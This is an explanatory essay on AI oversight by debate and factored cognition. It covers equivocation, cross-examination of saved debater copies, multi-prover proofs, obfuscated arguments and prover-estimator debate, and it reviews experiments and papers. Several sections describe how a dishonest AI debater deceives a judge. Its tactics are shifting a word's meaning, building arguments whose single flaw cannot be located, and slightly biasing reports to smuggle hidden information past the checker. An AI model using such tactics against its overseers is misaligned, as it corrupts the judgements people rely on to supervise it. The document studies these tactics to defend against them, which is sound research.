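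The first factor is the share of the ideal score that would remain if every worker returned the best partial result the format allows and the best available aggregator combined the results. The second is the share of that score that remains with the actual aggregator, and the third is the share that then remains after the workers' mistakes. If the factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the system keeps about 68% of the ideal score, and perfect workers would raise that only to 72%.

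In Ought's experiment, judges gave one percentage per step. If a judge doesn't also report how they read "dark", no rule for combining the percentages can recover that reading. This loss is part of the first factor, so better judges wouldn't reduce it.

One task that Xu and colleagues used shows how splitting a text can change what a phrase refers to. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one worker gets 3, 8 and 20 while another gets 5, 6 and 40. If each follows the original instruction, they return 8 and 6, which are correct for their own lists. The right answer for the full list is 5, which can't be worked out from 8 and 6. The instruction's meaning changes because "the list" now refers to a different list for each worker. Xu and colleagues had a planning model rewrite the instruction so that each worker returned its two smallest numbers, from which the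 aggregator could find the answer.

Splitting very long texts into parts matched or beat the strongest single model on most tasks, including question answering and summarisation. It did badly at identifying a speaker whose name the researchers had masked in a long dialogue, because the clues were spread across all the parts.

More recently, in *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) had models translate questions about American bridges into SQL, a database query language. In the divided version, one component wrote subquestions, others wrote a query for each, and another merged the queries. With GPT-4o, an older model, direct translation was right on 90 of 100 questions. The divided version was right on 85 or 86, depending on how often the system chose to split, and the researchers found no statistically significant improvement from splitting.

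Human annotators checked 258 of the subquestions and judged 96.9% of them valid. One question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges, and each state's rank by average bridge age and total deck area. The system should have ranked all the states, but it cut the list to 15 first and ranked only those. A state that was twentieth in the country could therefore appear as third in the answer. This is close to drift, since "rank" needs a comparison group and the group changed between steps. But the annotators judged only whether the subquestions were valid, not whether the query for each was correct, so we can't tell from the study how many errors arose in the merging itself.

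Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, measured splitting, solving and merging separately on a task of joining letters taken from a list of words. A common failure was that a mistake in a subproblem carried over into the merged answer. They told the merging model that it could fix mistakes it noticed. This works for an obvious gap, such as a subproblem that asks the model to reverse a list but doesn't include the list, but an answer that uses a word in the wrong sense has no such gap. Splitting helped only on harder problems, and in one setting it started to help somewhere between 20 and 50 words.

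Models often get the parts right and the whole wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning, so these failures can't all be counted as equivocations. *Composition Collapse* (2026) examined 251 apparent failures by models that had passed checks on the underlying facts. It classed 181 as genuine, and in 88 of those the model knew the dates but put them in the wrong order or misplaced the boundaries of an interval.

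*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has a model identify the premises of each step in a finished argument and check the step against those alone, which improved error detection in mathematics. The list of premises has to be complete, because *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) points out that methods which compare claims in pairs miss errors that depend on several premises. Even a complete list gives the judge the wording of the premises without showing what their terms meant when the argument established them.

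### Can people or models divide this kind of work at all?

Some alignment researchers think factored cognition is hopeless for most hard problems, for reasons that go well beyond equivocation. They point to ordinary companies, which have strong incentives to divide intellectual work well and often fail. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also a lawyer. Engineers on a complex project spend much of their time explaining things to each other, because the best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and only someone who understands both would see that.

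The critics also cite another Ought experiment, in which people worked on programming puzzles in relay, each spending a few minutes before passing on a shared document. According to one participant, people spent their time catching up and repeating each other's work, until somebody ignored the document and solved the puzzle alone. The critics grant that factories and markets divide some problems very well. But a safety method based on factoring has to divide nearly every problem it is used on, and failing to divide even one could spoil the result.

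Defenders reply that AI systems differ from office workers. Copies of one model needn't compete for credit or promotion. A good protocol takes effort to design, but every copy can then use it without repeating that work, and there can be far more copies than any company has employees. One defender had predicted that the relay would go badly, and thought that people could have done much better with a protocol agreed in advance. A leading critic accepted the point about protocols but wanted to see it tested, and doubted that having more copies would help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

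Much of this dispute is about solving problems, whereas Ought's film-review experiment was about checking arguments. Checking is probably easier to divide, because the author has already split the argument into steps. So the relay's failure doesn't imply that judges who each see one step must fail too. But using copies of one model as judges does little to prevent equivocation, because two copies that see "dark" next to different sentences can read it differently even with no conflict of interest. A shared protocol is more promising, since it could require a definition for every subclaim.

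*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a different problem with combining results. It considers a plan in which AI agents do safety research and someone combines the findings into an overall estimate of risk. Suppose two tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, both will clear it 1% of the time. If both tests rest on the same mistaken assumption, the figure could be as high as 10%, so an estimate that assumed independence could be ten times too low. This can happen even when each result is correct up to its stated uncertainty and every word keeps its meaning, so a check that made every judge read every claim in the same sense would not prevent it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good solution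 to this problem.

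## How did debaters exploit ambiguity, and can cross-examination stop them?

When a team at OpenAI staged debates between people in late 2019, dishonest debaters used ambiguous words to escape refutation. A shift in a word's meaning should be easier to catch in a debate than when separate judges each check one step, because an opponent has an incentive to look for the flaw and can show the judge where it is. The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate.

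### Physics puzzles and lay judges

In the debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, two people who understood a physics problem well argued in front of a judge who didn't. One argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions that need little calculation. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble inside is floating in water, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts?

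The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. It set the target this high because it wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, which a small average improvement over unaided judges wouldn't show.

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters. The judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and tended to rush. The team then found better judges and let them question the debaters, but the results were still unreliable, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate.

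The dishonest debater could usually avoid the weak part of their own argument. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges struggled to track which questions were still open. Dishonest debaters also divided the problem misleadingly and then made only true claims within that framework, which put the honest debater on the defensive.

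A more attentive judge wouldn't have solved this. Barnes told Filan that if two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know which one to pursue, so the team wrote rules that let them steer the debate through their objections.

### Narrower rounds, less context

Under the new rules, both debaters write at the same time. Each states a position and supports it with two to four claims, all within 250 characters. Each then writes objections to the other's argument, again in 250 characters. The author of the argument can concede or challenge each objection. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose that objection. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge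 decides who won the last round, and that decision settles the whole debate.

These rules made it harder to change the subject but made ambiguity a bigger problem. An unfamiliar concept is hard to describe precisely in 250 characters. Each round also separates a smaller piece of the argument from its context. The judge may look back at earlier rounds, but mostly concentrates on the last one. So a dishonest debater could wait to see which piece came under attack, then choose whichever meaning made that piece true.

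### Counting primes

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater correctly says there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). In the next round, they disagree about whether there are five primes up to 10 or four. In the last round, the dishonest debater claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10", and the honest debater says there is only one.

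The argument for five primes up to 10 could go like this:

1. There are three primes between 0 and 5.
2. There are two primes between 5 and 10.
3. So there are five primes up to 10.

Whether each line holds depends on whether "between" includes the numbers at the ends.

| "Between" includes | Line 1 | Line 2 | Adding them gives line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both ends | yes (2, 3, 5) | yes (5, 7) | no, it counts 5 twice |
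| only the upper end | yes (2, 3, 5) | no (7) | yes |
| only the lower end | no (2, 3) | yes (5, 7) | yes |
| neither end | no (2, 3) | no (7) | no, it leaves out 5 |

As in the argument about Marta, every row contains a "no" and every column a "yes", so a debater who can wait for an attack before choosing the meaning can defend any one part. The other debater can say that "between" includes both ends if the honest debater attacks line 2, or only the upper end if the honest debater attacks the addition.

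In the example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The dishonest debater answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The intervals then fit together, but the only prime in the second is 7, and even a judge who knows little mathematics can see that this is one prime, not two.

### The iceberg that sinks lower

Ambiguous expressions were harder to spot in the physics debates. In one problem, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

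An example with invented numbers shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the iceberg consists of 900 kilograms of ice, and a hollow below the waterline holds 200 litres of air. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces 900 litres, 700 taken up by ice and 200 by air. When the air escapes and water fills the hollow, the iceberg sinks until 900 litres of ice are under water. The ice now displaces 200 litres more than before, but the total displacement is still 900 litres, so the water level doesn't change and nothing spills.

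If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase would make the water spill over, but its displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used the first meaning when the opponent questioned the increase, and the second when the opponent questioned the spill.

"The displacement due to the iceberg" could also mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity, or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air. The displacement could even include displaced air. Any of these differences could decide whether a sentence about the iceberg is true.

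The honest debater could try to explain the trick by telling the judge that the opponent first relied on an increase in all the displaced water and is now defending only an increase in what the ice displaces. But this takes up much of the 250 characters, and the judge has to compare two rounds to follow it. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably, and they expected them to work less well with concepts less familiar than volume.

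The judge also could not simply rule against anyone who says something ambiguous, because honest debaters are sometimes ambiguous too. A dishonest debater could then win by finding any ambiguous phrase in the honest argument, even a harmless one.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes told Filan that she first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless, because an opponent can take the argument in too many directions. Christiano discussed the problem with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and who suggested putting the question to a version of the debater without the later knowledge. The procedure has four steps:

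1. When a debater writes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent chooses a statement and asks the saved copy about it, in at most 200 characters. The copy knows what came before the statement, but not which part of the argument the opponent went on to attack.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. The opponent may put the same question several times, perhaps ten, to copies that can't communicate with each other.
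4. The opponent decides what to attack, and may show the judge any of these questions and answers.

In effect, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant just after writing it. People can't copy themselves to answer that question later, but a language model can easily be questioned this way. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out that one can run several copies of the model, or just delete messages from its context before questioning it.

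In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. Barnes and colleagues consider three kinds of response.

If the copies mostly answer that it covers only the ice, the honest debater challenges the inference, because the ice can displace more without the total increasing. The honest debater can quote an answer to stop the opponent from switching to the other meaning.

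If they mostly answer that it covers the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes rather than sinking.

If the copies refuse to answer or say that neither description is right, the honest debater rephrases the question to address their objection. If they still won't commit to an answer, the honest debater shows the judge the exchange as evidence of evasion.

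The dishonest debater could also have each copy choose between the two meanings by coin toss, but ten copies would all give the same answer only about 0.2% of the time, and two conflicting answers are enough to show the judge a contradiction. The copies can't choose the more convenient answer either, because they don't know which part of the argument is under attack. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to show.

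Cross-examination works best if the honest debater can predict the answers. Barnes and colleagues assume that both debaters are copies of one model and that each knows everything the other knows. Being copies doesn't guarantee this shared knowledge, because each may spend its effort on its own side. Barnes mentioned to Filan that the debaters would also share activations, which are the model's internal computations.

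*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls the behaviour that cross-examination is meant to prevent "path-dependent lying". A dishonest debater can treat a proposition as true on one path through the possible arguments and false on another, whereas an honest debater has to give the same answer on both.

### When a precise description won't fit

A debater who must describe something too large for the transcript can't avoid being ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a computer that runs for 2ⁿ steps (about 10³⁰ for n = 100), with a memory too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater makes a false claim about what the memory contains when the run ends.

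If the memory were small, the honest debater could win by repeatedly halving the computation. The dishonest debater states what the memory contained at the start, middle and end. Since the final state is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and the honest debater challenges that half. After 100 rounds, the dispute is about a single step, which the judge can check.

When the memory is large, the dishonest debater can only give a short description of each state, and one description may fit an enormous number of precise states. If X, Y and Z describe the states at three successive times, many readings of Y might follow from some reading of X, and many others might lead to some reading of Z, even if no reading of Y does both. Each half of the sequence then looks fine, but on a different reading of Y. The honest debater would need to ask an impractical number of questions to find out which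 half to challenge.

Cross-examination can force the dishonest debater to commit to a precise memory state without writing it out. The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for one bit of the memory at one moment. If such copies usually give the same answer for each bit, their answers define a complete history of the computation, and the honest debater can find the step where that history goes wrong. When the debate reaches that step, the judge sees the error if the dishonest debater stands by the history, and if they change a bit instead, the honest debater can use an earlier copy to contradict them.

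To measure what this adds, researchers use complexity theory, which groups problems into classes by the resources needed to solve or check them. The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer with unlimited time can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues showed that perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE before a judge whose working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

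Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes everything in PSPACE and, most researchers believe, more. NEXP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, even if the proof is exponentially long. For example, suppose a short program describes a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, and the question is whether three colours are enough to give linked points different colours. A full list of the colours would prove that they are, but it would be too long for anyone to read.

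In the colouring problem, a debater who claims that three colours are enough has to give the same colour for a point every time the opponent asks, without knowing which neighbouring point the opponent has in mind. The opponent only needs to find one link between two points of the same colour, or one point for which the debater has given two different colours.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* shows how much work cross-examination saves the judge. In its protocol without cross-examination, the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. With cross-examination, one debater writes out the whole computation and the other points to an error, and the judge checks only that place. The judge's work then depends mainly on the length of a single question to a person.

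### Two provers who cannot confer

The idea of separating witnesses is older than AI debate. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes an interactive proof as an exchange between a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power and a more powerful but untrusted prover. Around 1990, complexity theorists showed that a verifier with one prover can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, and that a verifier with two provers who can't communicate with each other can settle exactly those in NEXP.

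Three statements, x, y and z, can each be true or false. The clause "x or y or z" fails only if all three are false, and "x or y or not z" fails only if x and y are false and z is true. There are eight clauses of this kind, and each rules out a different one of the eight possible assignments of true and false, so exactly one clause fails whatever the values of x, y and z. Suppose two provers falsely claim that all eight clauses can hold together.

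The verifier picks a clause at random and asks the first prover for values of x, y and z that satisfy it. The verifier then picks one of those three statements at random and asks the second prover for its value, without mentioning the clause. The provers pass if the first prover's values satisfy the clause and the second prover's value matches the one the first prover gave for that statement.

The second prover sees only a single statement, so their answers amount to one fixed assignment, and that assignment fails one clause in eight. If the verifier happens to pick that clause, the first prover can satisfy it only by changing the value of at least one statement. The verifier asks the second prover about that statement with a probability of at least 1/3. So each run catches the cheats with a probability of at least

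1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24, or about 4.2%.

The same calculation works for larger sets of three-variable clauses, provided that every assignment leaves at least an eighth of them unsatisfied. Cheating provers have at most a (23/24)¹⁰⁰ chance, about 1.4%, of passing 100 independent runs. Provers whose claim is true can agree on a satisfying assignment beforehand and always pass. The runs must happen one after another, because provers who saw all 100 questions at once might coordinate their answers.

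This method can be applied to ambiguous words if the first prover explains what the words in a step must mean for the step to hold, while the second prover acts as a dictionary and is asked only what one word means. In the argument about primes, any fixed meaning of "between" makes at least one of the three parts fail. Since there is only one ambiguous word to ask about, each run catches the trick with probability at least 1/3, and ten runs catch it about 98% of the time.

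The test is much weaker when an argument is long and has only one flaw. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps with three ambiguous words each, and some dictionary makes all but one of the steps hold. A run might have only a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding the flaw, and 100 runs would have about a 3% chance. Mathematicians can rewrite a formal claim so that any false version fails in many places, but ordinary arguments don't come in that form. Debate addresses this by letting an opponent choose where to look, which helps a lot if the opponent knows where the flaw is.

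The result about NEXP assumes that the opponent always finds the flaw in a dishonest argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano later called their hopes based on such results too optimistic, because the proofs give the debaters unlimited computing power. If the debaters have realistic limits, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, which have short proofs that a fast, randomized checker can verify. They also found that a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate, and cross-examination doesn't solve that problem.

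### Can a debater still escape?

A dishonest debater might avoid saying anything definite. When asked whether some claim C is true, the copy could reply that C is badly framed and neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues answer that the debater then can't use C later, because the opponent can show the judge that reply. A debater therefore has to commit to something to advance an argument. This seems right as long as the judge can tell evasion from a fair complaint, since some questions are badly framed and an honest copy should say so. Barnes and colleagues grant that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

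Honest copies may also word their answers differently. One commenter on Barnes and colleagues' post pointed out that comparing words would treat "dog" and "canine" as different answers, so somebody has to judge whether a difference matters. Another suggested asking only yes-or-no questions and ruling against a debater whose copies disagree. This avoids the wording problem, but a debater can prepare for it by always answering "yes". One remedy is to ask some copies whether the animal is a dog and others whether it is not a dog. An opponent could still ask something so obscure and irrelevant that honest copies would disagree by chance.

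The rule that lets an opponent choose which answer to show makes this worse. If an honest copy gives a careless answer 5% of the time, ten questions will produce at least one careless answer about 40% of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers would reveal that nine agreed, but would take more of the judge's time.

A harder problem is that one question may not settle the meaning. The answer "the ice and the air" leaves open whether "displacement" refers to volume or weight. If an idea needs more explanation than the judge can read, at least two readings will always remain. Barnes and colleagues reply, in what they call a hand-wavy argument, that cross-examination commits a debater to the whole argument from the start, so the opponent can ask about whichever detail matters. The opponent only needs to settle differences that could make a statement true on one reading and false on another,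 as Lewis argued about logic. Twenty ambiguous words might take twenty questions, but the judge may need to see only one of the answers. This depends on the opponent noticing which word matters.

Cross-examination is also less effective when an argument has several authors. Suppose one copy of a model wrote that cycling "is associated with" fewer sick days, and another copy, working on a later part, wrote that it "reduces" them. Each copy could explain its own sentence without contradicting itself. The opponent would have to ask the second copy whether "reduces" means "causes a reduction in", and then challenge the claim that the earlier part established this. These questions would make the change in meaning easier to prove, but the opponent would have to suspect it before asking them.

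Consistent answers can still be slanted. Holland and colleagues studied a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination in which debaters report probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. A debater can bias every report slightly and still win. Each biased report reveals only a little about some hidden matter that the debater wants to convey, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A judge who checks reports one by one will miss the pattern. Holland and colleagues propose comparing reports across several rounds, which limits this kind of bias but gives the judge more work.

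### Could training settle down?

Barnes and colleagues worried about what would happen when models learned to debate under these rules. A dishonest debater benefits if its opponent can't predict its answers but its own copies give consistent ones. The opponent is also a copy, so the debater's copies have no secret way to coordinate.

Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and a team loses if its members play different moves. In the ordinary game, it is best to choose each move a third of the time, but two teammates who did that here would match only a third of the time. A team does better by always playing the same move, but then the other team can predict and beat it. The first team would then want to switch, and so on without end. They think that debate with cross-examination also lacks an equilibrium,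 meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

They feared that this could make training strange or unstable. An honest debater doesn't have the same difficulty, since all its copies can report what they meant and it doesn't matter if the opponent predicts them. So the lack of an equilibrium may not stop honesty from winning. But a model that keeps trying new ways to deceive could still be hard to train, and the theory doesn't show how much this would matter in practice.

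### Versions for people

Since people can't be copied, Barnes and colleagues designed substitutes. In one, a debater who gets a surprising answer can take the debate back to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms what they meant, and the two replay the debate from there. Both have to act in good faith, because someone who expects to lose could keep going back forever.

The other substitute uses two teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. The debaters may write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. Suppose Ann suspects that Ben has changed the meaning of an earlier statement. Ben's partner reads the debate and notes only up to that statement, then answers the same question Ben answered. Ann's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Ben's partner. If the guess is right, Ann's team wins.

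Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this second version, and readers soon found a weakness. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose more than half the time should make a challenge even if it suspects nothing. A penalty for wrong guesses might not deter a team that was going to lose anyway.

Evidence from people that cross-examination helps is limited. Barnes and colleagues report that it seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. These examples show how it can defeat a particular trick, but they don't compare judges' accuracy with and without it.

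### What language models have shown so far

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published experiment measuring how much equivocation is caught when debaters question isolated copies of each other. In theory, the experiment should be easier with models than with people, because researchers can simply delete part of a model's context.

The closest test is probably *LM vs LM* (2023), where one model questions another to check whether a factual claim is correct. The models were GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT, both now far out of date. The examiner asked six or seven questions on average, including one or two rounds of follow-up. It rephrased the original question in about 60% of 96 sampled examinations. It also asked about other claims that would have to be true if the original claim was. For 9% to 15% of claims, the examiner never reached a clear decision, and the researchers counted these claims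 as rejected.

Asking about implications is close to what the honest debater does in the iceberg case, because a debater who says that "the iceberg" includes the air has to accept what follows from that. But the examiner looked for factual errors, and it questioned a single model over a conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them, which isolated copies can't do.

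*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instead dealt with ambiguity by requiring each model to argue consistently for the general position behind its assigned statement. It ran 200 debates, in which each model had three turns. Because the models had been trained to be truthful, the researchers were mainly worried that the one defending the false statement might drift towards its opponent's view and express it in different words, rather than that a debater would exploit two meanings. The rule is meant to keep the two positions distinct, but it doesn't test whether a debater uses a word in the same sense throughout.

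Shah and colleagues present cross-examination as a refinement of the theory, but none of the debate experiments they then describe includes it. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judges every current debate protocol insufficient in at least some way, including the one with cross-examination. A more recent protocol drops the exchange of counterarguments. AISI calls for an improved version that restores counterarguments and perhaps cross-examination, and suggests borrowing techniques from proofs with several provers.

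## Do later debate protocols and experiments close the gap?

Since 2020, most theoretical work on debate has been about stopping dishonest debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. The resulting protocols select more carefully which part of an argument a person should judge. This might also expose ambiguous words, although that wasn't the designers' main aim.

### A false claim that nobody can find

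*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from number theory. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without factoring the number, and no published method does that quickly on an ordinary computer. Whichever range the opponent picks, the dishonest debater can split it into ten more.

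Arguments about other subjects can have the same structure. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater can choose a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each claim in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false. The OpenAI team that ran the physics debates believed it could build obfuscated arguments for every problem it had studied. An honest expert can only answer that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest expert can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

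To a judge who checks a few steps, an obfuscated argument looks much like an equivocal one, because nearly every step passes. An obfuscated argument contains one particular false claim that someone with enough time or computing power would find. In the equivocal argument that Marta can put out a fire, however, no step is false until somebody specifies what "completed" and "qualified" mean. After that, anyone with a copy of the rules can find the bad step in a minute.

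### Writing the whole argument down

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make a debater write out the whole argument at the start, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The honest debater then needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem. If an AI system drafted a contract, a person would read only a small, fixed number of its sentences. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a debater who submits a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

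A complete text should make shifts in a word's meaning easier for the opponent to find, because the opponent can look up every use of the word. Convincing the judge is harder, because the opponent has to point to one place where the argument goes wrong, and in an equivocal argument every place is acceptable on some reading.

The protocol assigns each question a probability of "yes", which allows for judges who answer inconsistently because they are hesitant or careless. But that probability doesn't depend on what the question's words have to mean in the next step. If 95% of judges accept each step about Marta, the protocol can't record that they understood "qualified" in different senses in different steps.

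### Asking how likely each subclaim is

Writing everything down gives up much of the appeal of debate, which is that debaters spell out only the part in dispute. The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, prover-estimator debate, keeps this advantage. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find a flaw, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. A round goes like this:

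1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, with a rule for combining them that both sides know beforehand.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, and these imply a new probability for the claim.
4. The prover gains or loses in proportion to the difference between the old and new probabilities, depending on whether it predicted the direction correctly.
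5. The prover chooses the subclaim for the next round.

Suppose the estimator first gives a claim a 30% probability, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 70% for the claim. A prover that said "too low" gains 0.4 of that round's stake, while one that said "too high" loses the same amount. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's new probability. The stakes grow each round, so an honest prover that finally shows the estimator's error gains more than it lost earlier.

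This keeps a dishonest prover from gaining by obfuscation. Suppose the prover produces 100 subclaims, and both sides know that one is false but not which. The estimator can assign each a 99% probability of being true and still say the whole claim is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimator is wrong by only one percentage point. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point.

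A dishonest estimator could also respond this way to an honest argument whose 100 subclaims are all true. Honest provers therefore need arguments that don't depend on every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, even if the errors tend to occur together. For 100 subclaims that must all hold, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to be wrong. For some arguments that rest on a majority of the evidence, ρ is about 4.

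Only an honest prover needs a stable argument. A dishonest prover loses on average even with an unstable one, so the protocol can reject some true claims but shouldn't reward false ones. However, the calculation behind this result is demanding. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

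### Rejecting fragile arguments

The 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability incorrectly, which broke its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, then worked with Brown-Cohen on the simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li et al., October 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for Alice to defend in the next round, and this repeats until they reach one that a person can judge.

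Their example is again the modelling assumption that counts as justified if most correct papers in the field support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the true share is no more than half, Alice must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, since 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. That is a quarter of the papers on her list of supporters:

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

So if Bob checks one paper at random from the list, he catches a lie with probability at least 1/4, even if he knows nothing about the papers beforehand. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, one misdescribed paper could overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so Alice loses for making such a fragile claim.

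To apply this to other rules, Li and colleagues use a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible, and that sum is the sensitivity, ρ. If he then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion is false. With 99 papers, the results are:

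| What Alice claims | Errors needed to change the conclusion | Sensitivity | Chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 support it, and all must | 1 | 99 | 1% |

These chances multiply over the rounds. With a sensitivity of 4 and four rounds of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 256, and about 770 repetitions would raise that to 95%. That is a lot of debates, but far fewer than the roughly 96 million claims at the bottom of a full tree with 99 subclaims at every split. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns an answer to each question.

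Prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only on average, and the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does. In the newer protocol, honest play is best on every question, whatever the other side does. Another recent proposal, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), has a single AI system convince the verifier, without an opponent. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the answer would stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, or if those judgements have a special algebraic structure. But without an opponent, nobody is assigned to notice when a word changes its meaning.

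### Where an ambiguous subclaim gets in

Li and colleagues model a subclaim as a string of symbols with one correct answer, yes or no, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same assumption. Doubly-efficient debate can replace the fixed answer with a fixed probability, but it still assigns that probability to the question as written. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theoretical work on debate treated human judgement as a black box.

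This assumption does prevent one kind of drift. When a debate moves to a subclaim, the exact wording stays the same, so a debater can't establish "is associated with" in one round and use "reduces" in another. If the consultant in the cycling example uses "cycling reduces sick days" as a subclaim, the next round is about that sentence, and the consultant has to derive it from the firm's records. The jump from association to cause then happens within a single step. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify the rule that combines the subclaims, so somebody should notice the jump, but they may still miss it, as Ought's judges did with the review of the banned film.

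Equivocation goes undetected because the wording stays the same. Suppose Alice cites the signed register to support the claim that Marta can put out a fire, and uses the three steps of the safety officer's argument as subclaims.

A person who checks the rule sees all three subclaims together and correctly approves it, because the conclusion follows from them on any single reading. Three subclaims that must all hold have a sensitivity of 3, so the argument also passes a limit of 4. Whichever subclaim Bob then picks, the judge accepts it on the reading that makes it true, so repeating the debate 770 times wouldn't help. The proof that Bob will catch Alice assumes that each string has one answer, but here the answer depends on which sense the judge has in mind.

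Stability limits the damage when words shift in a few isolated places. Suppose 66 of 99 papers are said to "support" the modelling assumption, which is a good reason to accept it only if "support" means that a paper tested the assumption and found that it held. If five of those 66 merely report results that fit the assumption, 61 papers still support it in the required sense. Up to 16 could fail in this way without changing the majority.

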